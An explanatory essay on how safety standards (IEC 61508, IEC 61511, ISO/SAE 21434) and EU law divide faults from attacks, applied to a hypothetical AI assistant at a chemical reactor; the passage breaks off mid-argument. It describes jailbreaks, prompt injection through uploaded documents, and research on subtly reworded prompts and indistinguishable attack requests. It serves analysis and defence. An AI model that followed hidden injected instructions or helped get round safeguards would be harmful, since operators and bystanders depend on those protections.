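# Adversarial users of general-purpose AI models and the division between functional safety and security

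## What functional safety and security each protect against

Functional safety is the part of a system's overall safety that depends on its control and protection equipment working correctly. Examples of this equipment include refinery emergency shutdown systems, anti-lock brakes and railway signals. Security protects systems against people who try to damage or misuse them. Industry has mostly treated the two as separate jobs, with safety engineers looking for design mistakes and parts that break, and security engineers looking for intruders. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chat assistants, fit this division badly because an ordinary user can steer one towards harm by typing a request into the same text box that everybody else uses.

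Safety and security can be distinguished by intent or by the direction of harm. *Security-informed safety*, from the British government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), uses intent. It defines safety as relative freedom from harm caused by random or unintentional events, and security as freedom from harm caused by deliberate and hostile ones. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses direction, so safety concerns harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns harm the surroundings may do to the system. Both definitions classify a worn-out valve or a wiped database the same way. They differ when a person deliberately uses a system to hurt somebody else, which is a security matter by NPSA's definition because the act is hostile, but a safety matter by Bloomfield and Rushby's because the system harms its surroundings. This is one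 reason people still dispute the terms "AI safety" and "AI security".

### Hazards and safety functions

Much functional safety work follows IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or one of the standards derived from it for machinery, process plants and nuclear power. The current edition dates from 2010, and a third edition should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page.

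The standard defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines how severe the harm could be with how likely it is. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a chapter that goes through two of the standards clause by clause, describes how engineers assess and reduce risk. They list the hazards and identify the worst harm that could follow from each. They then estimate how often the hazard will arise and how likely the harm is when it does. If the risk is above the acceptable level, they redesign the system or add a safety function, which is meant to prevent a hazard or limit its effects.

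IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The hazard analysis identifies what the protection must do: when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The risk assessment determines how dependable the protection must be, which engineers call its safety integrity. This depends on whether an accident would bruise a hand or cut it off, and on whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

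Functional safety covers only protective measures that have to respond correctly to an input, such as a sensor that cuts the power to a motor before the windings overheat. Insulation that withstands the heat may protect against the same hazard, but it falls outside functional safety because nothing in it has to operate.

### Random and systematic failures

A safety function can itself fail, and IEC 61508 classifies these failures by cause. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as corroding contacts or weakening springs. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, explains that such failures may still occur at a predictable rate, which makes it possible to calculate their probability.

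A shut-off valve may stand open for months at a time, so a failure can stay hidden until somebody tests the valve or needs it in an emergency. If these hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that the valve has failed t hours after a test that found it working is about λt, as long as λt is small. With τ hours between tests, this probability rises from zero to λτ and drops back at the next test, so its average is λτ/2. If λ is two failures per million hours and the valve is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the average is 0.0088, which means the valve would fail in about one of every 114 emergencies. Testing twice a year would halve this average.

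Redundancy can lower the figure much further. If two valves sit one behind the other on a pipe, either can stop the flow. If each is out of order 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are out of order at the same time only 0.01% of the time. *Concepts and Requirements*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a related arrangement in which three pressure sensors vote and any two are enough, so the system still works if one breaks.

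The calculation holds only if the failures happen for unrelated reasons. A systematic failure has a cause in a specification, a design or a procedure, and only a change to that cause removes it. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives examples that include programming errors, a valve installed in the wrong direction, and a gas detector left covered after commissioning. Such a fault can go unnoticed for years because it has no effect until its triggering condition occurs, and then it can cause a failure each time the condition recurs. Adding copies does not help, because two computers that run the same faulty program will fail together on the same input.

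Engineers can't use records of worn parts to estimate a failure rate for specification mistakes, so they rely on disciplined development. They review requirements, restrict the programming languages and tools, test at several stages and control every later change. Some evidence supports this focus. IEC (2022), in an overview of the standard, cites a study of 34 control-system incidents by the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them, in changes after commissioning in 20%, and in design and implementation in 15%. The sample is small, but it suggests that worn-out parts are unlikely to be the main cause of such incidents.

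IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic, but *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics can still apply to software. A program that fails on a given input will always fail on that input, but if the inputs arrive at random, the failures occur at random too. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its surroundings. The same program will fail more often at a site where the troublesome input is more common.

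### Safety integrity levels

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest. Each level has a target range for dangerous failures, which are those that stop the function from providing protection. Engineers count these failures per demand for functions that act rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, and per hour for functions that act often or continuously.

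| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |

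The valve with the yearly test, at 0.0088, falls just inside the SIL 2 band. Lundteigen and Rausand round a year to 10,000 hours. By their rough estimate, a SIL 2 function must fail less than once in 100 demands if it acts rarely, and less than once in 100 years if it runs continuously. They give process shutdowns as typical of SIL 1 and SIL 2, protecting pipelines from excess pressure as a case for SIL 3, and railway signalling as a common case for SIL 4.

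The last column is the reciprocal of the failure probability per demand. In the IEC overview's example, an unprotected process would kill one person about every ten years. A SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lower that to about one death every 800 years, without making the accident itself less severe.

A function may fail less often than the bands' lower limits, but the standard does not let an engineer claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, or in a billion hours. The bands deal mainly with hardware. For software and specification errors, a SIL works more as a set of rules on technique, which become stricter as the level rises.

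### Threats, vulnerabilities and attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects many security terms in an online glossary. Its *cyber threat* entry defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access or the destruction of data. The most common definition under *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. This includes weaknesses triggered by accident, because NIST's term *threat source* covers both people who exploit a weakness on purpose and situations that trigger one by chance.

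A vulnerability therefore closely resembles a systematic fault. Both can remain in a design for years with no visible effect. A safety engineer usually expects the triggering condition to occur occasionally in normal operation, whereas an attacker searches for it.

A threat model describes how hard an attacker will look for weaknesses, and with what means. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines the exercise as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence. In practice, a threat model states who might attack, what they want and what they can reach, and therefore which attackers the defender does not undertake to stop. Attacker capability covers money, skill, staff and access. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, grades adversaries by level and puts nation-state militaries, possibly backed by an intelligence service, at the top. The US National Academies call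 an adversary who can organise an attack on an industrial scale a "high-grade threat", and hold that nobody can build a system guaranteed to withstand one.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy describes attackers by the property of the system they want to violate, by their capabilities and access, and by what they know of the model's learning process.

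Attackers matter to functional safety because they can invalidate a safety analysis without breaking any component. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* gives the example of a reactor whose reaction gives off heat. A malicious intruder could make the reactor overheat. The intruder could also make it overheat daily when engineers had assumed, from experience, that this would happen at most once a year. The extra wear might then invalidate their analysis. Or the intruder could stop the protective shutdown from acting.

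### General-purpose models, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A general-purpose model is an AI model that accepts open-ended input, usually text, and performs many tasks that nobody specified in advance. The same model may draft letters, write programs and answer questions about chemistry. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this makes safety work difficult because hazards lie in a system's surroundings, which the developer of a model intended as a component for many applications does not know. Much of the early analysis then falls to whoever builds the application. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that trained pilots and operators run many critical systems, so the engineers of those systems did not have to provide for the untrained public.

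Safeguards are measures developers use to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They also add safeguards around it, such as input and output filters and account bans for people who abuse the service. An adversarial user is a person with normal access who tries to make the system do what its safeguards should prevent.

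A jailbreak is user input that bypasses a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests, so an attacker does not need a new one for each question. In its account of the NIST taxonomy, Cisco classifies such attacks as misuse, in which the attacker prompts the model directly, gets around its defences and obtains output that could hurt other people.

In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document. The model reads them during an innocent task and follows them as though they came from the user, who may not know that anything is wrong. Usage of the term varies, and the NIST taxonomy calls attacks through the prompt itself "direct prompt injection". It is less confusing to keep "prompt injection", without an adjective, for instructions hidden in other material.

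### What a user may be trying to do

The machine with the covered blade also illustrates how users differ in purpose. Intended use is the use the supplier had in mind, in which the operator lifts the cover, the blade stops, and the operator cleans it.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a machine may have a brake that stops it when someone lifts the cover for occasional cleaning. An operator who finds that lifting the cover is faster than walking round to the switch may stop the machine that way fifty times a shift, until the brake wears out. The operator means no harm, and the supplier could have predicted the misuse by watching people work.

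Malevolent action is a deliberate act meant to cause harm or to defeat protection. A worker with a grudge might disable the interlock so that the blade keeps turning when the next person lifts the cover. A worn brake could put that person in the same danger, but without anyone intending it. IEC 61508 mentions both misuse and malevolent action in its clause on hazard analysis, but treats them differently.

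### A reactor with an assistant

Suppose a small chemical plant has a reactor running a reaction that gives off heat. The product comes out right only if the temperature stays close to a chosen value, the set point. A control system measures the temperature and adjusts the cooling and the feed of raw material to hold it there. Operators choose the set point from a control room and change it between products.

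If the reactor still overheats, a separate safety function shuts off the feed, and without fresh material the reaction dies down. This function has its own temperature sensors, logic and valve. Engineers chose its activation temperature when they designed the plant, and operators do not change it in their daily work.

The owner has recently added an assistant built on an outside developer's general-purpose model. Operators type requests to it in ordinary language, such as asking why last night's batch ran warm or telling it to bring the next one down by two degrees. The assistant also reads the maintenance notes, which technicians and visiting contractors write as free text after each job. It can send set-point changes to the control system, which handles them like commands from an operator's console. The assistant has no connection to the safety function. The developer trained the model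 to refuse harmful requests and sells the same model to schools, law firms and software companies.

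## How standards and law divide faults from attacks

IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider hostile acts when they look for hazards, but it leaves nearly all the work that follows to other documents. Most of those documents assume an attacker who has no right to use the system. They fit less well when an authorized operator deliberately asks the reactor's AI assistant for a dangerous temperature.

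### The hand-off in IEC 61508

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces three clauses from Part 1 of IEC 61508:2010 that set the boundary between safety and security. Under clause 7.4.2.3, engineers "shall" determine the hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, reasonably foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, they "should" carry out a security threats analysis. Under clause 7.5.2.2, engineers who have identified threats "should" analyse vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements. In IEC documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company can conform to the standard without doing either analysis. Clause 1.2 excludes requirements for security policies and services from the standard's scope. Notes to the clauses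 refer to IEC 62443, a separate series on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance.

The other parts add little about security. Part 2, on hardware, has no clause on it. Part 3, on software, requires a component's safety manual to describe any security measures its makers took against listed threats, but it does not require them to take any.

For the reactor, an analyst must therefore record that a hostile operator could overheat it. The standard then requires protection against overheating, whatever the cause. It does not require anyone to work out how the operator might disable that protection, or to stop the operator from doing so. Peter Ladkin, a software dependability specialist who served on the teams that maintain IEC 61508, criticises this omission in *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (2019). He points out that the security requirements need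 not address the threats that engineers found, and that nobody has to fulfil those requirements.

The first edition of the standard listed only faults and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Ladkin explains that attacks fit badly under misuse because the standard ties misuse to common human behaviour, whereas a skilled person may need months or years to find a flaw in digital equipment. The second edition solved that problem by adding the reference to malevolent action, but it kept the words "reasonably foreseeable". Ladkin asks whether anyone in 2009 could have foreseen an attack like Stuxnet, the malware that reached a guarded Iranian centrifuge plant and became public in 2010. Many people would say no. A company that runs a few centrifuges today could argue either way about whether such an attack on it is foreseeable. The malware exists and others may have copied it, but the state agencies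 that supposedly built it would have no interest in such a company.

In Britain the wording has legal consequences, because the Health and Safety Executive has for about two decades used conformity with IEC 61508 as a guide to whether to take enforcement action after someone is harmed. Ladkin, who is not a lawyer, argues that a company's duty of care extends to hazards from any source, including attacks. A company that follows the standard exactly might therefore still fall short of its duty.

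The maintenance teams considered two opposite remedies. Ladkin proposed changing each "should" to "shall", making the security requirements address the vulnerabilities found, and making the finished system meet those requirements. The rival proposal would remove malevolent action from the hazard analysis. Its supporters argue that safety and cybersecurity are different qualities and belong in different documents. Ladkin suspects that the way companies are organised is another reason for their view. Safety departments consist mostly of specialist engineers, while security departments have traditionally looked after fences, locks and guard dogs. Many companies have not equipped the two to work together.

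### The third edition

Neither proposal was adopted in full. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, complained that the committee draft IEC circulated in 2022 left out cybersecurity almost completely. The later voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), does require engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, for every relevant phase of the system's life. It sets no other requirements on malevolent action, and it expressly excludes precautions that might stop unauthorised persons from damaging functional safety.

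The scope clause of that draft also contained a stronger sentence, under which it was "essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases if an assessment had identified a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk. That sentence is missing from the final version's scope text, as given in the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). It may have been removed because ISO and IEC drafting rules keep requirements out of scope clauses. The remaining text divides the work much as the 2010 edition did.

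The third edition is not yet in force. The catalogue entry lists it as in development, with voting to close on 13 November 2026.

### A mandatory assessment for process plants

IEC 61511, the standard derived from IEC 61508 for process plants, is stricter and would apply to the reactor. Clause 8.2.4 says that a security risk assessment "shall" be carried out to identify the vulnerabilities of the plant's safety instrumented system (SIS), the equipment that performs safety functions. The assessment must describe the threats, including intentional attacks and human error, along with their likelihood, their consequences and the measures against them. Clause 11.2.12 requires the design to have the necessary resilience against the identified risks. These requirements close much of the gap that Ladkin found in the parent standard. They date from the 2016 edition, which IEC (2026) still sells with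 a 2017 amendment.

The duty is mandatory but loosely specified. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, object that the standard does not define what kind of assessment it requires or when a plant must repeat it. They want continuous assessment because safety hazards change slowly, but security risk can jump when somebody discovers a new flaw. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* criticizes the standard for requiring access control without guidance on who should have access. A plant's security guards may not be safe to trust with the control system, though some people would trust them because they already protect the site. Guards on patrol can watch each other, but a guard standing next to a colleague at a keyboard can't necessarily see what the colleague is doing.

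The clause also focuses on the SIS, which the reactor's assistant is not connected to. An assessor could reasonably conclude that nobody can corrupt the shutdown function through the assistant, and end the assessment there. But a hostile user could still make the reactor overheat more often than the safety analysis assumed. A note allows but does not require the plant to fold the SIS assessment into a wider one that covers all its automation, which would be the natural place to catch this problem.

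### Road vehicles and the rating of attacks

Carmakers divide the work between two standards. Since its 2018 edition, ISO 26262, their functional safety standard, has required companies to maintain effective communication between functional safety and cybersecurity staff, but it does not prescribe the security analysis itself. On a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant praised ISO 26262 for requiring companies to consider security without going into more detail. Thomas (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, replied that this might be satisfactory for a safety standard, but that developers and assessors would then have to search for an approved way to comply. He knew of no international standard that provided one.

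ISO/SAE 21434 supplied one for road vehicles in 2021. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the security counterpart of hazard analysis. The analysis has seven parts:

1. Identify the assets, such as the braking commands on a car's internal network.
2. Describe threat scenarios, for example that somebody forges a braking command.
3. Rate the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, finance, operation and privacy.
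4. Trace the attack paths by which each scenario could come about.
5. Rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for instance) or accept it.

The safety ratings in the third step draw on the severity classes of ISO 26262, so both teams can judge an injury on the same scale. The fifth step departs furthest from hazard analysis. A safety engineer would estimate how often a hazard arises, but a TARA estimates how hard the attack is. The standard allows several ways to do this. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and an annex gives example values:

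| Factor | Easiest case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several bespoke tools: 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

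The scale in ISO/SAE 21434 shows how a TARA would treat the reactor's users, although the standard does not cover chemical plants. If an outsider needs more than six months and several kinds of expert, those two factors alone give the attack 27 points, so its feasibility is rated very low. If an operator needs no more than a week to find a harmful request that works, using public knowledge and the ordinary console, the time scores one point and everything else scores none, so the attack is rated highly feasible. The method therefore handles authorised users well, because legitimate access lowers the score. However, the analyst has to consider the operator as a possible attacker in the second step, and the scoring does not prompt this.

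### The security environment

The third edition of IEC 61508 refers to IEC TR 63069 for advice on coordinating safety with security. This technical report, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC, 2019), explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its main concept is the "security environment", defined as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) quotes the report's first guiding principle, that engineers should evaluate safety functions assuming the countermeasures work. In effect, the safety team analyses hazards as if no attacker could get past the security team's countermeasures.

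Leaving out attacks makes the safety team's task manageable. StJohn-Green and Wetherill explain that reliability calculations normally treat component failures as independent and the people at the controls as honest. An adversary can break both assumptions, for instance by making pumps oscillate while the sensors give false readings. Safety engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to trace accidents back to combinations of failures, and security engineers use a similar diagram called an attack tree. But nobody can show that an attack tree is complete, because it contains only the attacks the engineers thought of. A safety team that had to cover every attack would have no clear stopping point.

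Ladkin accepts that countermeasures should be effective, but objects to taking their effectiveness for granted. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, points out that the IEC report includes no suggestion to check the security assessment for completeness. He prefers the definition from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, which describes a security environment partly by the threats and attackers it must protect against. A safety engineer can then see which attackers are missing from the list, and knows not to assume protection against them. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, calls the IEC notion of a security environment "overly-strong".

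A protected space also needs a boundary, and some systems have no practical one. Ladkin recalls a railway engineer at a safety conference who objected that nobody can put fences around a railway. A hostile employee poses a similar problem in a factory. The headings of IEC TR 63069 place reasonably foreseeable misuse under safety, and the prevention of malevolent and unauthorised actions under security. An operator with a valid password and bad intentions is therefore a security matter, even though the operator is already inside the space that security protects. Every ordinary user of a general-purpose model also starts inside that space.

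IEC plans to turn the report into a technical specification, which could impose requirements. *Framework for safety and security*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN, lists April 2025 as the start date. Ladkin saw an earlier proposal for this conversion in 2022 and found that it differed little from the existing text.

### Triton

In 2017, intruders reached the SIS of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, a Triconex system from Schneider Electric. StJohn-Green and Wetherill call this the first reported cyber-attack on such a system. The malware became known as Triton, and no AI was involved. The intruders apparently made a mistake that set off an integrity check among the system's three redundant channels and revealed their presence. They had invested a lot of time and skill, and StJohn-Green and Wetherill infer that anyone who works this hard to undermine an SIS probably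 has a wider goal, such as causing a major accident.

Safety analysts who assumed the countermeasures were effective would have credited this SIS with its full risk reduction while intruders were inside it. The redundancy helped, but more careful intruders might not have triggered the check. After the attack, at least one manufacturer advised customers not to leave an SIS permanently connected to the control network. StJohn-Green and Wetherill also recommend re-examining accidents that earlier analyses dismissed as not credible, because an adversary may be able to cause them.

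Engineers disagree about how much a plant can do against an attack. Ladkin heard a senior safety engineer at a very large company claim that nobody could effectively have done anything about Triton, a view Ladkin calls a misled mindset. Much simpler failures also breach the boundary around a plant's systems. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* draws on a 2015 survey of nuclear plants by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found operators charging their phones from USB ports in control rooms. In 1992, malware from a remote maintenance contractor's computer entered a plant's systems through his private connection. The connection's careful design helped the malware get in, because it protected everything the contractor sent.

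### Deliberate acts by people with access

The phone users and the contractor meant no harm. Standards also address people who deliberately misuse their access, but the standards divide these cases in ways that leave gaps.

ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in poor light. The 2022 edition includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance feature too much. It excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A driver who sets out to make the car behave dangerously would therefore fall outside ISO 21448. ISO/SAE 21434 would cover the case only if the analyst lists the car's own driver as a threat.

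Machinery engineers have more experience with users who work against the protection. ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks for machine guards, calls disabling or bypassing an interlock "defeat". Designers have to consider why somebody might want to do this, and make it harder to do with readily available objects such as tape, coins or screws. A typical reason is that the guard slows down a routine task, and a good remedy may be to redesign the machine so that the task is easy with the guard in place. This works for a worker who wants to finish the job, but it would not dissuade one who wants to hurt the next person at the machine.

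That second worker should be a matter for security, but the security documents for machinery only partly cover them. IEC 62061, the functional safety standard for machine controls, leaves specific security measures to another document, according to IEC's (2021) description of its scope. That document is now a technical specification, IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (IEC, 2023). It focuses on intentional malicious actions but excludes intentional manipulation of hardware, such as rewiring or exchanging components, and foreseeable misuse through physical bypass. It therefore covers a saboteur who alters a safety controller's program but not one who rewires the interlock. ISO 14119 deals with the rewiring saboteur's methods, though its main remedy addresses a different motive.

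### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), was written specifically for AI and covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The reactor is closest to the second case because a conventional shutdown function limits what the assistant's commands can cause.

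The report treats resilience to "adversarial and intentional malicious inputs" as a property of the AI system, alongside transparency and hardware problems. This makes hostile input a concern for safety engineers, whoever supplies it. But the report devotes only about one of its more than 70 pages to the subject and, as a technical report, sets no requirements.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is due to succeed it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use with functional safety standards. The writers come from an AI committee and a functional safety committee, neither of which specialises in security. BSI, the British standards body, says Part 3 includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to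 the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

Progress on TS 22440 also affects IEC 61508, because the 2025 draft of the third edition relies on it. The draft divides AI software into three classes. It applies directly to class I, and to class II with the extra requirements of TS 22440. For class III, it offers safety integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the software. TR 5469 reserves class III for techniques that neither existing standards nor known additional methods can adequately cover. A general-purpose model would probably belong in class III, because nobody specified its tasks in advance. If so, the new edition would apply to the reactor's shutdown function but not to the assistant's software.

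In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for cars. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component, by systematic errors or by random hardware errors. A deliberately manipulated input could also produce an inadequate output, but the document starts from the component's shortcomings and does not analyse the person exploiting them.

### European law

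The European Union's Machinery Regulation and AI Act make some of these distinctions legally binding. This year, lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the table uses the new dates reported by The National Law Review (July 2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Provision | Deliberate acts it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Malicious attempts by third parties; intentional corruption of critical software and data | 20 January 2027 |
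| AI Act, Article 9 | Reasonably foreseeable misuse, by anyone | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance | As for Article 9 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Any that could create a systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose AI code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Jailbreaks and similar attacks on a model's safeguards | Voluntary; published July 2025 |

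The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must record interventions in that software, including legitimate ones. An employee who reprogrammed a safety controller would therefore leave a trace, but typing a dangerous request would not modify any software. IEC TS 63074 has a clause on the same subject, and its countermeasures, which include multi-factor authentication, network design and control of remote access, mostly restrict who can access the system.

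The duty of resilience in Article 15 of the AI Act has a similar limit, since it covers attacks by unauthorised third parties. The reactor's operator is authorised and, as an employee of the company that uses the assistant, is hardly a third party. On a literal reading, the duty does not cover a jailbreak by this operator. But the article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err, and it does not specify who supplies those inputs, so a court could read it more broadly.

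Article 9 offers a firmer basis. It requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse much as IEC 61508 does and does not limit it to innocent behaviour. Ladkin's doubt about whether a sophisticated exploit counts as common behaviour would apply here too, but it is weaker for a plain-language request that many users are likely to try. But Article 9 covers only high-risk systems, and the assistant may not be one, because chemical plants are not among the Act's listed areas of critical infrastructure and the assistant is not a safety component.

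Article 55 may apply to the developer of the underlying model whether or not the plant's assistant is high-risk. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, and does not limit that testing to attacks by outsiders. The code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, has a safety commitment that requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. A separate security commitment covers unauthorised access to the model and theft of it. The code thus treats a hostile user with a valid account as a safety problem, whereas IEC TR 63069 assigns malevolent action to security.

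The code covers authorised users more directly than any of the industrial standards, but only for a narrow range of harms. It singles out loss of control over AI, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An operator who talks the assistant into an unsafe set point endangers one plant, which is well below the scale of harm that counts as systemic under the AI Act.

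## Why an attack through ordinary input defeats the division

A safety team can leave attackers to a security team only if both can tell what counts as an attack. With a general-purpose model they often can't, for reasons that form a short argument:

1. Safety engineers can set attacks aside only if something distinguishes an attack from a normal demand, such as the channel it comes through, the person who sends it or the form it takes.
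2. A general-purpose model accepts open-ended text as part of its normal function, from authorised users and often from third parties too.
3. Some of this text leads the model to behave harmfully.
4. Nobody can therefore remove attacks from the model's input before the hazard analysis begins.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true, and each of them needs some defence.

### Channel, sender and form

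Conventional plants use all three signs, namely channel, sender and form. A data diode closes a channel to attackers. It is a glass-fibre link with a laser at the plant's end and a detector at the other, so readings can leave the plant but nothing can travel back in. Passwords check the sender. A controller checks the form of a command when it rejects one outside the permitted range.

All of these checks sometimes fail. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* lists weaknesses including undocumented internet connections, unchanged factory passwords, and official software updates that contained malware. But engineers can say what went wrong in each case and correct it without removing anything the plant needs.

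A hostile employee is harder to exclude because they use the right channel and have a valid password. Security experts count such insiders among the greatest threats, according to the same chapter. Conventional equipment still limits the kinds of commands they can give. An operator at the reactor's console can choose a set point and do a few other things, so a safety engineer can list the possible commands and work out what each would do, whatever the operator's motive.

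The reactor's shutdown function responds to a rise in temperature whoever caused it, so it does not need to recognise an attack, which is a good reason to have one. But engineers also have to decide how dependable the shutdown must be, and that depends on how often the reactor will overheat. If they estimate that frequency from years of work by honest operators, they are assuming that nobody will attack.

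### What open-ended input takes away

A general-purpose model removes the limit on the form of input. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, a report by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues on a November 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, compares such models with older image classifiers. A classifier that tells cats from dogs cannot tell cars from aeroplanes, and nobody expects it to, but people expect a language model to be useful on any question they can put into words. This makes it much harder to predict where they will use it, what they will ask and how well it will perform.

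The user also may not have written the text. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) gives the example of an employee who receives a PDF from outside the company and uploads it to an assistant connected to email and calendars. The file may be harmless, but if the system is susceptible to prompt injection, the upload gives a stranger a possible way to attack it. Checking who uploaded the file would not help, because that person is a real employee.

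Reading the text does not always reveal the problem. In a talk that Günnemann and colleagues summarise, Lujo Bauer of Carnegie Mellon University described research on services that improve people's prompts. By slightly rewording a prompt, a dishonest service could make a model up to 78% more likely to mention a chosen brand, political entity or country. Users could not tell the altered prompts from honest ones. The result is evidence that innocent-looking text can change what a model does, although promoting a brand is far less serious than overheating a reactor.

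The third step requires only that some harmful input exists. At the seminar, Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania presented a theoretical result that attackers can always subvert a model's rule-following. The cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to weigh the parts of their input against each other. This kind of result does not establish how much work an attacker would need to find the right input. Wong also presented experiments in which a dedicated attacker's requests were indistinguishable from benign ones, so no filter that examines requests one at a time could separate the two.

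In another talk, Ilia Shumailov of the AI Sequrity Company said that effective, practical defences against prompt injection remained limited. Newer models may resist it better, but a working group at the seminar warned that a new model can appear safer than it is because its training included the test scenarios.

Specialists disagree about which team should deal with a jailbreak. The working group put it under safety, because it makes a model answer requests that it should refuse, and kept security mainly for hijacking through hidden instructions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) puts jailbreaks by attackers under security, but places misuse in general where the two fields overlap. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats the broken safeguard as a security failure and the harm that follows as a safety matter.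 If a company's safety and security teams classify jailbreaks differently, each may assume that the other has analysed them.

### Three routes to harm at the reactor

An intruder can create a hazard, make one more frequent or stop a safety function from working, as the overheating example in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* showed. How far the reactor's assistant makes each of these possible depends on who supplies the text.

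A hostile operator can create a hazard by asking the assistant for a set point that is too high. The operator may not need a jailbreak, because the model's developer does not know which temperatures are dangerous in this reactor. But the assistant adds little to the danger here, because the operator could enter the same number at the console.

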